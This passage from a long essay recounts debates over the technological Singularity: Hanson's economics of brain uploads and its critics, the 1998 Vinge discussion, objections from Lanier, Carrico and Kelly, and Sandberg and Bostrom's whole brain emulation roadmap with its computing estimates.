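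Once a computer can do any job, computers can supply labour. Labour's weight of 0.25 therefore moves from α to γ, which rises to 0.27. The formula now gives a growth rate of 0.104 ÷ 0.23, or 45 per cent, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers insisted on human beings for work that made up a fifth of labour's weight, the doubling time would be 27 months, and human wages would rise with the economy. Hanson called his estimates conservative, but some of the model's assumptions are generous, such as that capital never wears out and that factories produce new machines instantly.

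History suggested an even higher rate. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published in June 1998, Hanson estimated that the switch to fast growth was about a century and a half away unless some special technology brought it forward. That September, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) began fitting curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, described the data well. He used the same idea ten years later in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article.

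| What was growing | Doubling time, May 2000 version | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 15 years |
| The next economy | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | A week to a month |

In the 2000 version, each economy grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as whatever came before it. Another jump of that size would cut a doubling time of 6.3 years to about two weeks. The industrial figures differ because economists observed a doubling time of 15 years, while Hanson's preferred model had the economy still accelerating towards 6.3 years. The 2008 article predicts a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which would shorten 15 years to between three weeks and three months. The article's forecast of a week to a month fits the older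 figure of 6.3 years better.

The forecast rests on two or three past jumps, and the prehistoric data are very thin. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for 2000 with the economy's actual 37-fold growth. A simpler model predicted 35-fold growth, but the one he preferred predicted only 22-fold. That model also put the midpoint of the move to industrial growth in 2020, and the world economy has since grown far more slowly than the 11 per cent a year implied by a 6.3-year doubling time. His 1998 paper on machine intelligence cited a projection of a one- to two-year doubling time from around 2025, which has not happened either.

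Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate growth modes. Hanson had tried a curve of that kind, but it predicted infinite output in 2004 and fitted the data worse than separate modes did, with an average error of 10 per cent against less than 2 per cent.

Hanson's reason for expecting uploads to bring the next jump is stronger than his curve-fitting. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect the whole economy, whereas a revolution in manufacturing alone would affect less than a tenth of the US economy. According to the 2008 article, growth would be fast because factories could make workers much faster than parents can raise them, the cost of each worker would fall with the price of computers, and computers would improve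 faster as more people used and studied them.

In Hanson's economy, each upload is about as able as the person it came from. Growth comes from uploads being numerous and cheap, rather than from each machine designing a better one, as in Good's loop. Hanson thought that most innovation consisted of small gains by the people who built and used things, and that improving any one part did little for the whole. He therefore expected many firms to grow together, each buying from the others, with no single mind leaving the rest behind. He had already doubted Vinge's version of the Singularity in 1998, and in a 2008 post, "Emulations Go Foom", he considered how far the first team to copy a mind might pull ahead.

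### Would governments allow it?

The bioethicist James Hughes called the 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson found the passage in 2006, and the two argued by e-mail for several weeks. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

Hughes thought voters who heard this forecast would try to ban uploading, and would have good reason to. He wanted a basic income, limits on copying and laws to protect uploads at work. For example, a law might reserve 30 per cent of every upload's computing time for its own enrichment. He also wanted governments to slow the transition.

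Hanson replied that he had described what would happen with little regulation because economists usually start there, and that this did not make him an opponent of regulation. Hughes remained sceptical, with some reason, since the essay does advise against delay. Hanson also had a practical objection to the proposed laws. In his example, an upload costs $1 a year to run, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers for a new business. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. He could instead secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently, or work out how many people it takes to make each product. Every country would have to join in, or the business would move to a "free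 wage zone".

Hughes answered that governments do not abandon labour law just because some employers break it, and that better technology would make enforcement cheaper. He agreed that enforcement would require global governance. By the end, the two agreed more about what regulation would involve than about whether it was worth having.

Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whom to help. Hughes wanted to transfer money from rich to poor, but Hanson questioned who would count as poor. A million copies of one person might each have almost nothing but be very rich as a family. A human might have a far larger income than any upload but be closer to starvation, because food costs more than electricity. Hanson also counted people who did not yet exist. He thought that creating an upload is good if its life is worth living, so a law that raises wages by preventing most uploads from existing also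 prevents a great deal of good. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights. Anyone who agrees has much less reason to object to strict limits on copying.

### *The Age of Em* and its critics

Hanson expanded the essay into a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, in which an "em" is an emulated person. He had previewed it in a talk, Hanson (2012), *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, which describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers only days with two hours of work, although the copies have done 2,000 hours between them.

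The book assumes that the economy doubles every month and that humans live well on their investments, as pensioners do now. If a human's savings grew at the same rate, $1,000 would become about $1 million in ten months, though rents in the ems' crowded cities would also soar.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, had already accepted the wage argument. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* gives his slogan for it, "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon had argued that population growth makes people richer, and Thomas Malthus that it keeps them poor. But Caplan disliked the book and listed ten objections to it on the website Econlib.

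Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson had based it partly on history and partly on 3D printers, which can print half their own parts in about three days. If making the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. Caplan answered that zoning laws, scarce resources and slow human officials would limit growth long before it reached that rate, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. In the exchange that Econlib (2016) published, Hanson replied that farming and industry must have faced similar obstacles, which people eventually overcame. Caplan thought faster growth would also meet new bottlenecks sooner. Hanson's precedents show that growth can jump, but people had centuries to adapt to the last jump, and he was allowing them only a few years.

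Caplan also expected firms to copy the most docile people they could find and treat them as slaves. Hanson replied that slavery had been uncommon in history and that fear is a poor motivator for difficult work. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked well in fear of execution. Hanson added in *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias) that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to upload would either expect good treatment or be killed against their will. Hanson also reviewed the literature on slavery, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found some of his statements "simply wrong". The dispute matters greatly to the ems but has little effect on the wage forecast, because an owner who feeds a slave and an employer who pays a subsistence wage spend about the same.

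Caplan also doubted that the humans would have a comfortable retirement. Ems might live through a hundred generations in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance over the year would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

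The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thought the ems would not stay human for long. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he argued that firms could edit ems to feel as if they were always on stimulants, or take control of the parts of their brains that register reward. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships all help people work, so competition would preserve them. His reply is plausible for the early years, when nobody knows how to remove one trait without damaging others. Over a longer period, it conflicts with the 1994 essay, in which competition removes every pleasure that takes more away from work than it adds.

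### AI agents as copyable workers

Alexander also doubted that ems would come before AI. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. He concluded that the rest would take centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside much larger surveys with shorter estimates, and that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biology that does the same job. AI came first, so the premise of the 1994 essay has failed.

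The wage argument doesn't depend on that premise, as Hanson's own model shows. Barnett applies the argument to AI that can replace human workers in every task in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic theory, is less definite about pay. Full automation of production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, but a smaller share of a much larger total could be worth more or less than before.

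Once a company has trained an AI agent in 2026, it can run as many copies as it has computers for, which is the property that mattered most to Hanson. Unlike his lawyer, these agents have no minimum income, so the price of their work can fall to the cost of computing if enough companies compete to sell it. Selection also differs because developers and customers decide which agents to copy, and no agent needs to be willing to live in poverty.

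Agents cannot yet replace people across nearly all jobs. The programmers in Der Spiegel's report, for example, still had to check the code that AI wrote. In Hanson's terms, the AI complemented their work and made the checking more valuable. This is evidence about how programmers work, but not about what they will earn. His model predicts falling pay only after machines can do the checking too, so it would not be refuted by steady wages before then or confirmed by job losses in a few trades. A better test would be an occupation in which agents do the whole job and several companies sell them. Human pay there should fall towards the price of computing time, unless customers will pay extra for a person.

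## The case against expecting an explosion

Hanson thought that uploads might one day make the economy double within weeks, but he did not believe that superhuman minds would transform the world simply by being clever or fast. He also thought that those who did had never stated their argument clearly enough to test. In 1998 he tried to get a testable version from Vinge.

### The discussion of September 1998

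Conversations about the Singularity tended to wander, so Hanson organized one on a single subject, Vinge's concept, with a set timetable. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment. They included Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, none of whom contributed. Thirteen people, including More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself, contributed up to 1,500 words each. Vinge answered them one by one, and from 6 to 20 September anyone on the Extropians list could join in.

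Vinge began by claiming that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress, and that once it existed, further progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In his replies, he said that most people he met doubted the first claim, but the commentators mostly attacked the second.

Hanson thought the real issue was timing. In his opening post, *Singularity* (1998), he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept almost any change over a billion years, but Vinge expected changes of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge's support for this was an analogy. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster, and computers would run such tests faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do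 the thinking, and he raised two objections:

- Growth had risen greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains ran no faster.
- Computers had become enormously faster over the past century, and growth had barely changed.

The first objection shows only that growth can have other causes. The second is stronger. Hal Finney answered it by suggesting that there was a threshold, and that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. If they do a thousandth as much as people, doubling their number adds a tenth of 1 per cent to the total, too little for economists to notice. After ten doublings they do as much as people, and the next doubling raises the total by half. Finney acknowledged that his answer works only if computers can do the same kind of thinking as people.

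Hanson replied that even then, if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge. That would still be growth of 41 per cent a year, or 32-fold in a decade. By this point the two men were arguing about whether a very fast change would take years or weeks.

### Why smarter minds might not speed up

In his written comment, Hanson examined the feedback in more detail, asking readers to imagine an engineer that works on making itself 1 per cent smarter. If the next 1 per cent is always equally hard, each step takes less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each step makes the engineer 1 per cent faster but the next step is 2 per cent harder, each step takes about 1 per cent longer than the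 one before.

He gave examples of such slowing. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of study add less and less. Average IQ scores had risen steadily through the century without accelerating, although people had learned better ways to think and teach. Computers had made engineers far more productive, but chips were not improving any faster, because they had also become harder to design. None of these cases involves a mind that can redesign itself, which Yudkowsky considered the crucial difference, but they show that a feedback loop can exist for decades without causing an explosion.

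Max More added that a superhuman mind would have to rely on a slow world for money, experimental results, and the cooperation of people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford made a similar point, and Vinge answered that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. That is possible, but they would have to build it with the slow world's factories, so More's objection still applies to the early stages.

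Late in the discussion, Hanson questioned the speed explosion that Yudkowsky had described in 1996, which assumes that twice as much thinking halves the time needed for the next doubling of computer speed. Hanson doubted that twice as many chip researchers would halve that time, and asked whether anyone had figures on how many there had been. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why this loop should become explosive.

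Yudkowsky replied that he had meant his description to illustrate feedback, not to make a technical argument. He added that, given a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. This claim was definite, but it rested on his confidence in his own design.

### Vinge's odds and Hanson's verdict

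On 15 September Vinge ranked the outcomes from most to least likely, though he called it foolish to bet:

1. a very hard takeoff among networks of many small computing devices;
2. no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of software;
3. intelligence augmentation, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single superhuman organism.

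The two futures Vinge thought most likely were thus opposites. To explain the second, he imagined a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a tenfold increase in hardware makes software one step better, a millionfold increase makes it only six steps better. He did not claim that the law was true, and admitted that he had no measure of software quality.

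He did suggest how to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept specifying exactly what their systems did, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems became less predictable and more like living things, he thought a Singularity was more likely, and that people might describe these systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. The trained networks of the 2020s are unpredictable in this way, so the sign he associated with a Singularity has appeared. This is good evidence that complexity did not stop programmers, but little evidence of how fast later progress will be.

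Hanson gave up the next day, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that Vinge meant by "singularity" only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, Hanson thought, but they were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them. Yudkowsky had already objected that Vinge was busy, and that if someone else supported the vision with a coherent analysis, "that counts too". He was right that an idea can have better advocates than its author. But Hanson had wanted to stop people from replacing each failed argument with a different one, and the discussion had shown how easily that happened.

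### Are companies already superhuman?

Sullivan suggested that the Singularity had already happened, or that people were living through it. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. He compared the market to an ocean of minds that forms large structures for particular tasks, such as putting people on the Moon, and dissolves them afterwards. A chief executive is only human, but makes decisions after thousands of other people have done the preparatory thinking. Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives and make such organisations more efficient, but he thought the process itself would stay much the same and that an economist might see only a modest rise in national income.

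Vinge was sympathetic to this view. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference saying that humanity had merged into a larger organism centuries ago.

If companies count as superhuman, then superhuman intelligence can arise without an explosion, which undermines any argument that it must cause one. A company can hire more people and organise them better, but it cannot make their brains faster, copy its best engineer or shorten the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a new one. These limits matter to Good's loop, and AI and uploads would remove them. Sullivan's example therefore counts against the idea that intelligence beyond one person's is enough by itself to cause an explosion, but it counts much less against an explosion among minds that can copy and alter themselves.

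### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped create virtual reality, thought the outcome that Vinge ranked second was far more likely than an explosion. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that computers would soon become masters of matter and life. He argued that people would have to write the software that started the process, and that they had given no evidence that they could.

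Hardware doubled in speed every year and a half or so, but software seemed to get slower and more bloated. Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier it had taken an hour. On a far faster machine it now had to run overnight. He gave several reasons:

- Many tasks grow faster than the data. If a program has to compare every file with every other, ten times as many files means a hundred times as many comparisons, and a computer ten times faster takes ten times as long.
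- Parts of a system improve at different rates. His disks had grown faster than the connections that read them.
- Software is "brittle", meaning that it breaks before it bends. Large programs contain old code that later programmers must work around, and under time pressure they take shortcuts that make it worse.

Lanier also argued against the idea of self-improving programs. In every case he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. For example, germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He expected that if hardware improved for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, the result would be "a planet of helpdesks" where nearly everyone maintained computers.

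Some replies to Lanier's essay were brief. On the Extropians list, J. R. Molloy agreed that software had failed to keep up, but called this old news and dismissed the essay as a "whining diatribe". In a reply that a list member quoted in 2002, the philosopher Daniel Dennett told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism".

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied in more detail. He invited Lanier to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer, and said that programs felt slow because users kept demanding more from them. In 1985, speech-recognition software cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 and made fewer mistakes. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. In his experience, three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. If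 four people needed three months for what had taken twelve people a year, that is a twelvefold gain, or a doubling about every seven years, which is consistent with his estimate.

The estimate also supports part of Lanier's complaint. Kurzweil thought that hardware doubled every year, so over thirty years it would improve about a billionfold and programmers only 32-fold. His better answer was that nobody had to write intelligence line by line. Neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods could develop complex behaviour that their designers had not specified, and they were less brittle than ordinary code. He expected researchers to learn how to arrange them by studying the brain, and thought it conservative to predict detailed models of all its regions within thirty years.

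The programmer Eric Raymond later questioned whether software was unusually brittle. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), he pointed out that a small mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects.

Kurzweil was right about the method. Lanier had mocked the hope that a neural network might grow until it had a flash of insight. Networks have since improved greatly with size, though they also needed better training methods and vast amounts of text. They turned faster hardware into greater ability, which Lanier had thought would take intellectual achievements he could not foresee, and they did so without the detailed brain models Kurzweil had relied on.

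### Carrico on prophecy

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, objected more to how people talked about the engineering than to the engineering itself. In 2007 he criticised what he called "superlative" talk, in which practical questions about medicine, computer security and wealth become visions of immortality, superintelligence and an end to scarcity. A new treatment for ageing, for example, raises questions about who will pay for it and who will get it. He thought that people who talked about living for ever were making a prophecy and had stopped asking those questions. He also saw religious patterns and much of the Extropians' libertarian politics in talk of the Singularity.

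A reader signing as "Utilitarian" answered Carrico's claims one by one. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality was out of reach, that enthusiasts neglected politics, and that some AI developers had made overconfident forecasts for years, but argued that the comparison with religion did not settle whether the enthusiasts' claims were true. People take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics to get well, and one has to examine the medicines to find out which work. Utilitarian saw nothing transcendental in the claim that a machine's self-improvement would go through a period of rapid feedback, and thought it should be examined in the same way.

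Another critic of the movement said that a member of the SL4 list had written in 2004 that he had almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to code an AI, and that nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that an amateur had close to zero chance of destroying the world this way, but thought a serious organisation might succeed. When the critic called the technological projections "extremely, extremely dubious", Utilitarian asked for a number. The critic replied that a number would give a false sense of precision.

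Without some estimate, nobody can compare a small chance of catastrophe with other problems, but the estimates people gave on the lists were often little more than guesses. Carrico's diagnosis of motives and his political complaint need separate answers. An explosion might occur even if every believer in the Singularity were looking for a substitute for heaven. His political complaint would matter even if an explosion were certain, because people would still have to decide who controlled the machines.

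### Did people choose dates to suit themselves?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made the charge of wishful thinking more precise. He reported that the dates people predicted for the Singularity seemed to cluster just before their own expected deaths, in time to save them. He named the pattern after the journalist Joel Garreau and the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed it among her colleagues.

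A LessWrong reader raised the issue in 2009, somewhat alarmed to realise that his own forecast for uploading fell close to the end of his expected lifespan, though 10 or 20 years too late to save him. Another reader, who knew several of the people on Kelly's list, replied that the data were terrible. The ages in this table are the year given minus the year of birth.

| Person | Date in Kelly's list | Age in that year | Objection on LessWrong |
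|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2004 | 31 | He spread his estimate over the whole century and beyond |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2005 | 26 | This was the early end of a range that ran to 2020, and he later disowned it |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2045 | 97 | He expected brain emulation and longer lives in the decade before |
| Marvin Minsky | 2070 | 143 | He had also said "5 to 500" years |

Even before any correction, these four entries do not fit the claim. Two of the dates are half a century too early, and Minsky's is long after any normal lifespan. Correcting the list supports Kelly's claim in one case, because Kurzweil would be in his eighties or just past ninety in the 2030s. The critic singled out only these entries, and others on the list may fit better.

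The critic also objected that Kelly had left Turing and Good off his list, as well as scientists such as Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees, who expected superintelligent machines to arrive long after their own deaths. People who think the Singularity is more than a century away rarely make announcements about it, so a list of announcements will contain mostly early dates. Including Turing might have helped Kelly's case, since he expected machines to do well in his conversation test by about 2000, when he would have been 88.

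If Kelly were right, young people should predict later dates than old people. The critic saw no such pattern among those sampled, and suggested a proper test that would choose people for their knowledge of AI, write to them, and ask for a range of years with a probability attached. Until someone did that, Kelly's hypothesis was interesting but had very little evidence behind it. The bias is plausible. Vinge had said in 1998 that his interest in the subject probably came from inner needs, and that any thinker who denied having a bias was "at least self-deceiving".

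### Which doubts have aged well

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes of this kind are mostly about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to transform society, and "skeptics". They think the two sides hold different assumptions that no experiment can settle, such as how far ahead anyone can forecast and whether progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

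This describes Hanson and Vinge well. They disagreed little about what computers could do in 1998, but Vinge compared computers to the arrival of human thought, while Hanson compared them to earlier changes in the economy. Yudkowsky made the same observation at the time in a parody of the Bible, in which the Singularity revealed itself to each man according to his profession. But the argument doesn't explain every dispute. Whether software could make good use of faster hardware was a question about technology, and the success of trained networks settled it.

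Hanson's doubt about easy gains has held up best. He asked for figures on chip research, and economists have since collected them. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper which found that research productivity had fallen in a range of fields, including chips, farming and cancer research. Across the whole economy, it may be halving about every 13 years, in which case total research effort must double in that time to keep overall progress steady. An explosion is still possible, because progress would speed up at first if AI could double the effort every year. But if research gets harder because people have already found the easy ideas, faster research will use up the remaining ideas sooner. Nobody in 1998 had measurements to show which effect would be stronger.

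His observation that faster computers had barely raised growth remained true for a long time. Fisher and Severini note that productivity growth in most industrial countries had slowed over several decades. Finney's reply also still holds, because computers could not do most human work during those decades, so the record up to the early 2020s is a poor guide to what happens once they can.

The sceptics were also right to distrust extrapolated curves, including their own. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90. Kurzweil accepts that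 each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new one takes over when the old one flattens, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Data on past technologies cannot show whether the next one will arrive on time. In a postscript to his essay, Lanier (2000) had also asked whether trends like Kurzweil's came from an arbitrary choice of milestones.

Carrico's political complaint has become more relevant as AI has become more powerful. He had argued, and Utilitarian agreed, that major technologies would come from ordinary institutions such as large companies, universities and governments, as AI did. Fisher and Severini add that believing in an inevitable transformation puts pressure on people to get there first. Vinge had imagined such a race between two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better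 technology and take very big chances in the final hours.

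## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Lanier had argued that faster computers would achieve little until people wrote much better software. Hanson's idea offered a way around this, which was to copy a brain without understanding it, as programmers can port software without understanding how it works. Leitl's whole programme also depended on this idea. For years, though, people on the lists had only rough guesses about whether it would work.

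In May 2007 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a two-day workshop on the question for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Hanson and Leitl took part. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a 130-page "roadmap", came out of the discussions. Hanson welcomed it on Overcoming Bias as a major milestone on what he thought was the most likely route to artificial intelligence.

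### Parts and rules

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is a more exact version of Hanson's. They propose that copying a brain takes only a record of its parts and their connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. These rules are local, in that what a synapse does next depends on its present state and on the signals and chemicals that reach it. A computer can therefore update the parts one by one without anyone knowing what they achieve together. Suppose the brain joins the colour and shape of an apple into one perception by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. The neurons in a correct model will fire in rhythm too, even if its programmers have never heard of the idea.

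The two call such a model an emulation and distinguish it from a simulation. Let x be the state of a brain and f the rule that produces its next state:

x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t))

A simulation must give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, but it can reach them by any rule. An emulation must also follow the brain's own rule, though possibly in a different notation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either remember the event or admit that it did not.

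Even an emulation would not match the original's behavior for long. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the copy behave as the original might have with slightly different noise in its cells.

The hypothesis depends on several assumptions. A computer must be able to compute everything important that the brain does. Scientists must understand the brain's smallest parts well enough to model them, a scanner must be able to detect the relevant properties of those parts, and someone must be able to build a computer that can run the model. There must also be a level of detail below which nothing matters, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation".

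A digital computer has a level below which details can be ignored. A copy only has to track the ones and zeros, not the electrons, because a slightly different voltage still counts as a one. Small eddies in turbulent water alter large ones, so there is no such level and a forecast has to include both. Experimenters can sway an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances in a brain sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple formula could stand in for the chemistry, or at the concentrations of molecules inside a cell. They accepted that if there is no cut-off, emulating a brain will be impossible.

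### From a dead brain to a running program

They expected the first method to destroy the brain, because slicing dead tissue looked much easier than scanning a living head. The work would go as follows:

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into very thin slices.
2. Electron microscopes photograph every slice. The workshop's consensus was that the images should resolve details of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
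3. Software corrects distortions, fills in lost data and traces each neuron from slice to slice.
4. More software identifies the types of cell, finds the synapses, estimates properties such as their strength, and enters everything in a database.
5. A computer runs the model, which is connected to a simulated body in simulated surroundings, or to a robot.

Step 4 was the doubtful one. Only electron microscopes could resolve synapses, but they revealed little about chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom's open questions included how much of a cell's function anyone could deduce from its image.

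They also proposed a series of increasingly demanding tests. An early model need only sleep and wake like a brain of the right species, while a better one would show the species' full range of behaviour and learning. An upload must also resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. They suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the copy still knew what the animal had learned. They set aside whether a human emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

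### How much computing power?

The answer depends on the copy's level of detail. The Roadmap lists eleven levels, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to include individual clusters of proteins.

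At level 4, the model tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse. The calculation is short:

1. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>4</sup> synapses each, which makes 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. Updating one synapse takes about 10 arithmetical operations, so updating all of them once takes 10<sup>16</sup>.
3. The model needs 1,000 updates for each second of brain activity, so it takes 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second to keep up with a living brain.

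Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives 10<sup>18</sup>, apparently by mistake. The correct product is a hundred times the figure in the Extropian FAQ, which assumed a tenth as many synapses and counted one bit per signal.

To turn such figures into dates, they assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would grow tenfold every 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers, or every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary machines. The dates below show when $1 million would buy enough processing power for one human brain.

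| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents along each neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2068 |
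| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and the activity of genes as well | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

Correcting the slip moves the level 4 dates to about 2023 and 2048. A project with $1 billion could begin 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one, so even on the slow trend it would reach level 5 by 2049. This fits their rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. But the computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million within the range that most of the workshop favoured. The dates are also only for hardware, and don't depend on whether anyone ever scans a brain.

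More recent estimates are lower. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a mouse has a thousandth of a human's synapses, so a level 4 model of its brain would need about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues, using simple model neurons, estimate about 10<sup>14</sup>. A single top graphics chip can calculate that fast, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and the model would need one or two terabytes. The work therefore has to be spread over several chips, and moving data between them becomes the bottleneck. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of their findings, concludes that the main barrier is now a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms.

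### Horgan, Koch and Tononi

IEEE Spectrum's 2008 Singularity issue, which carried Hanson's article on growth, also published critics. The science writer John Horgan argued that nobody would upload a mind until neuroscientists had cracked the "neural code", the rules by which electrical signals in the brain represent perceptions, memories and intentions. Neuroscientists had several candidates, such as how often a neuron fires and the exact timing of its signals, and Horgan thought the code might vary from person to person.

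Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis directly answers Horgan's objection. A program that imitates an old games console can run the console's games without decoding them, and a model that reproduces every neuron's signals will reproduce whatever code they contain. The objection still partly applies at a lower level, because the model needs finer time steps and more accurate synapses if exact timing matters than if only the rate of firing does. Someone who doesn't know the code has to copy everything that might be part of it, which takes more work and allows more errors.

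The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing in the same issue, believed that machines could be conscious but doubted that copying brains was the way to build them. They pointed out that biologists had published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but two decades later nobody had a working model of it. They thought tracing all the synapses in a human brain was close to impossible, and perhaps not useful, because the strengths of synapses keep changing. They preferred to start with a simplified design based on the mammalian brain and let it evolve.

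Changing synapses are a much smaller problem for copying a brain than the failure to simulate the worm C. elegans. A copy needs the synapses as they were at the moment of copying and the rules by which they change, and it can then change in its own way. But if a wiring diagram and some local rules were enough, the worm's 302 neurons should have been easy to simulate.

### Kurzweil's million lines of code

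Kurzweil hoped for more from brain scanning than Sandberg and Bostrom did. He expected AI researchers to learn the brain's methods from it, as he had told Lanier. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he pointed to early models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, as signs that this had begun. He expected this understanding to come before copies of particular people.

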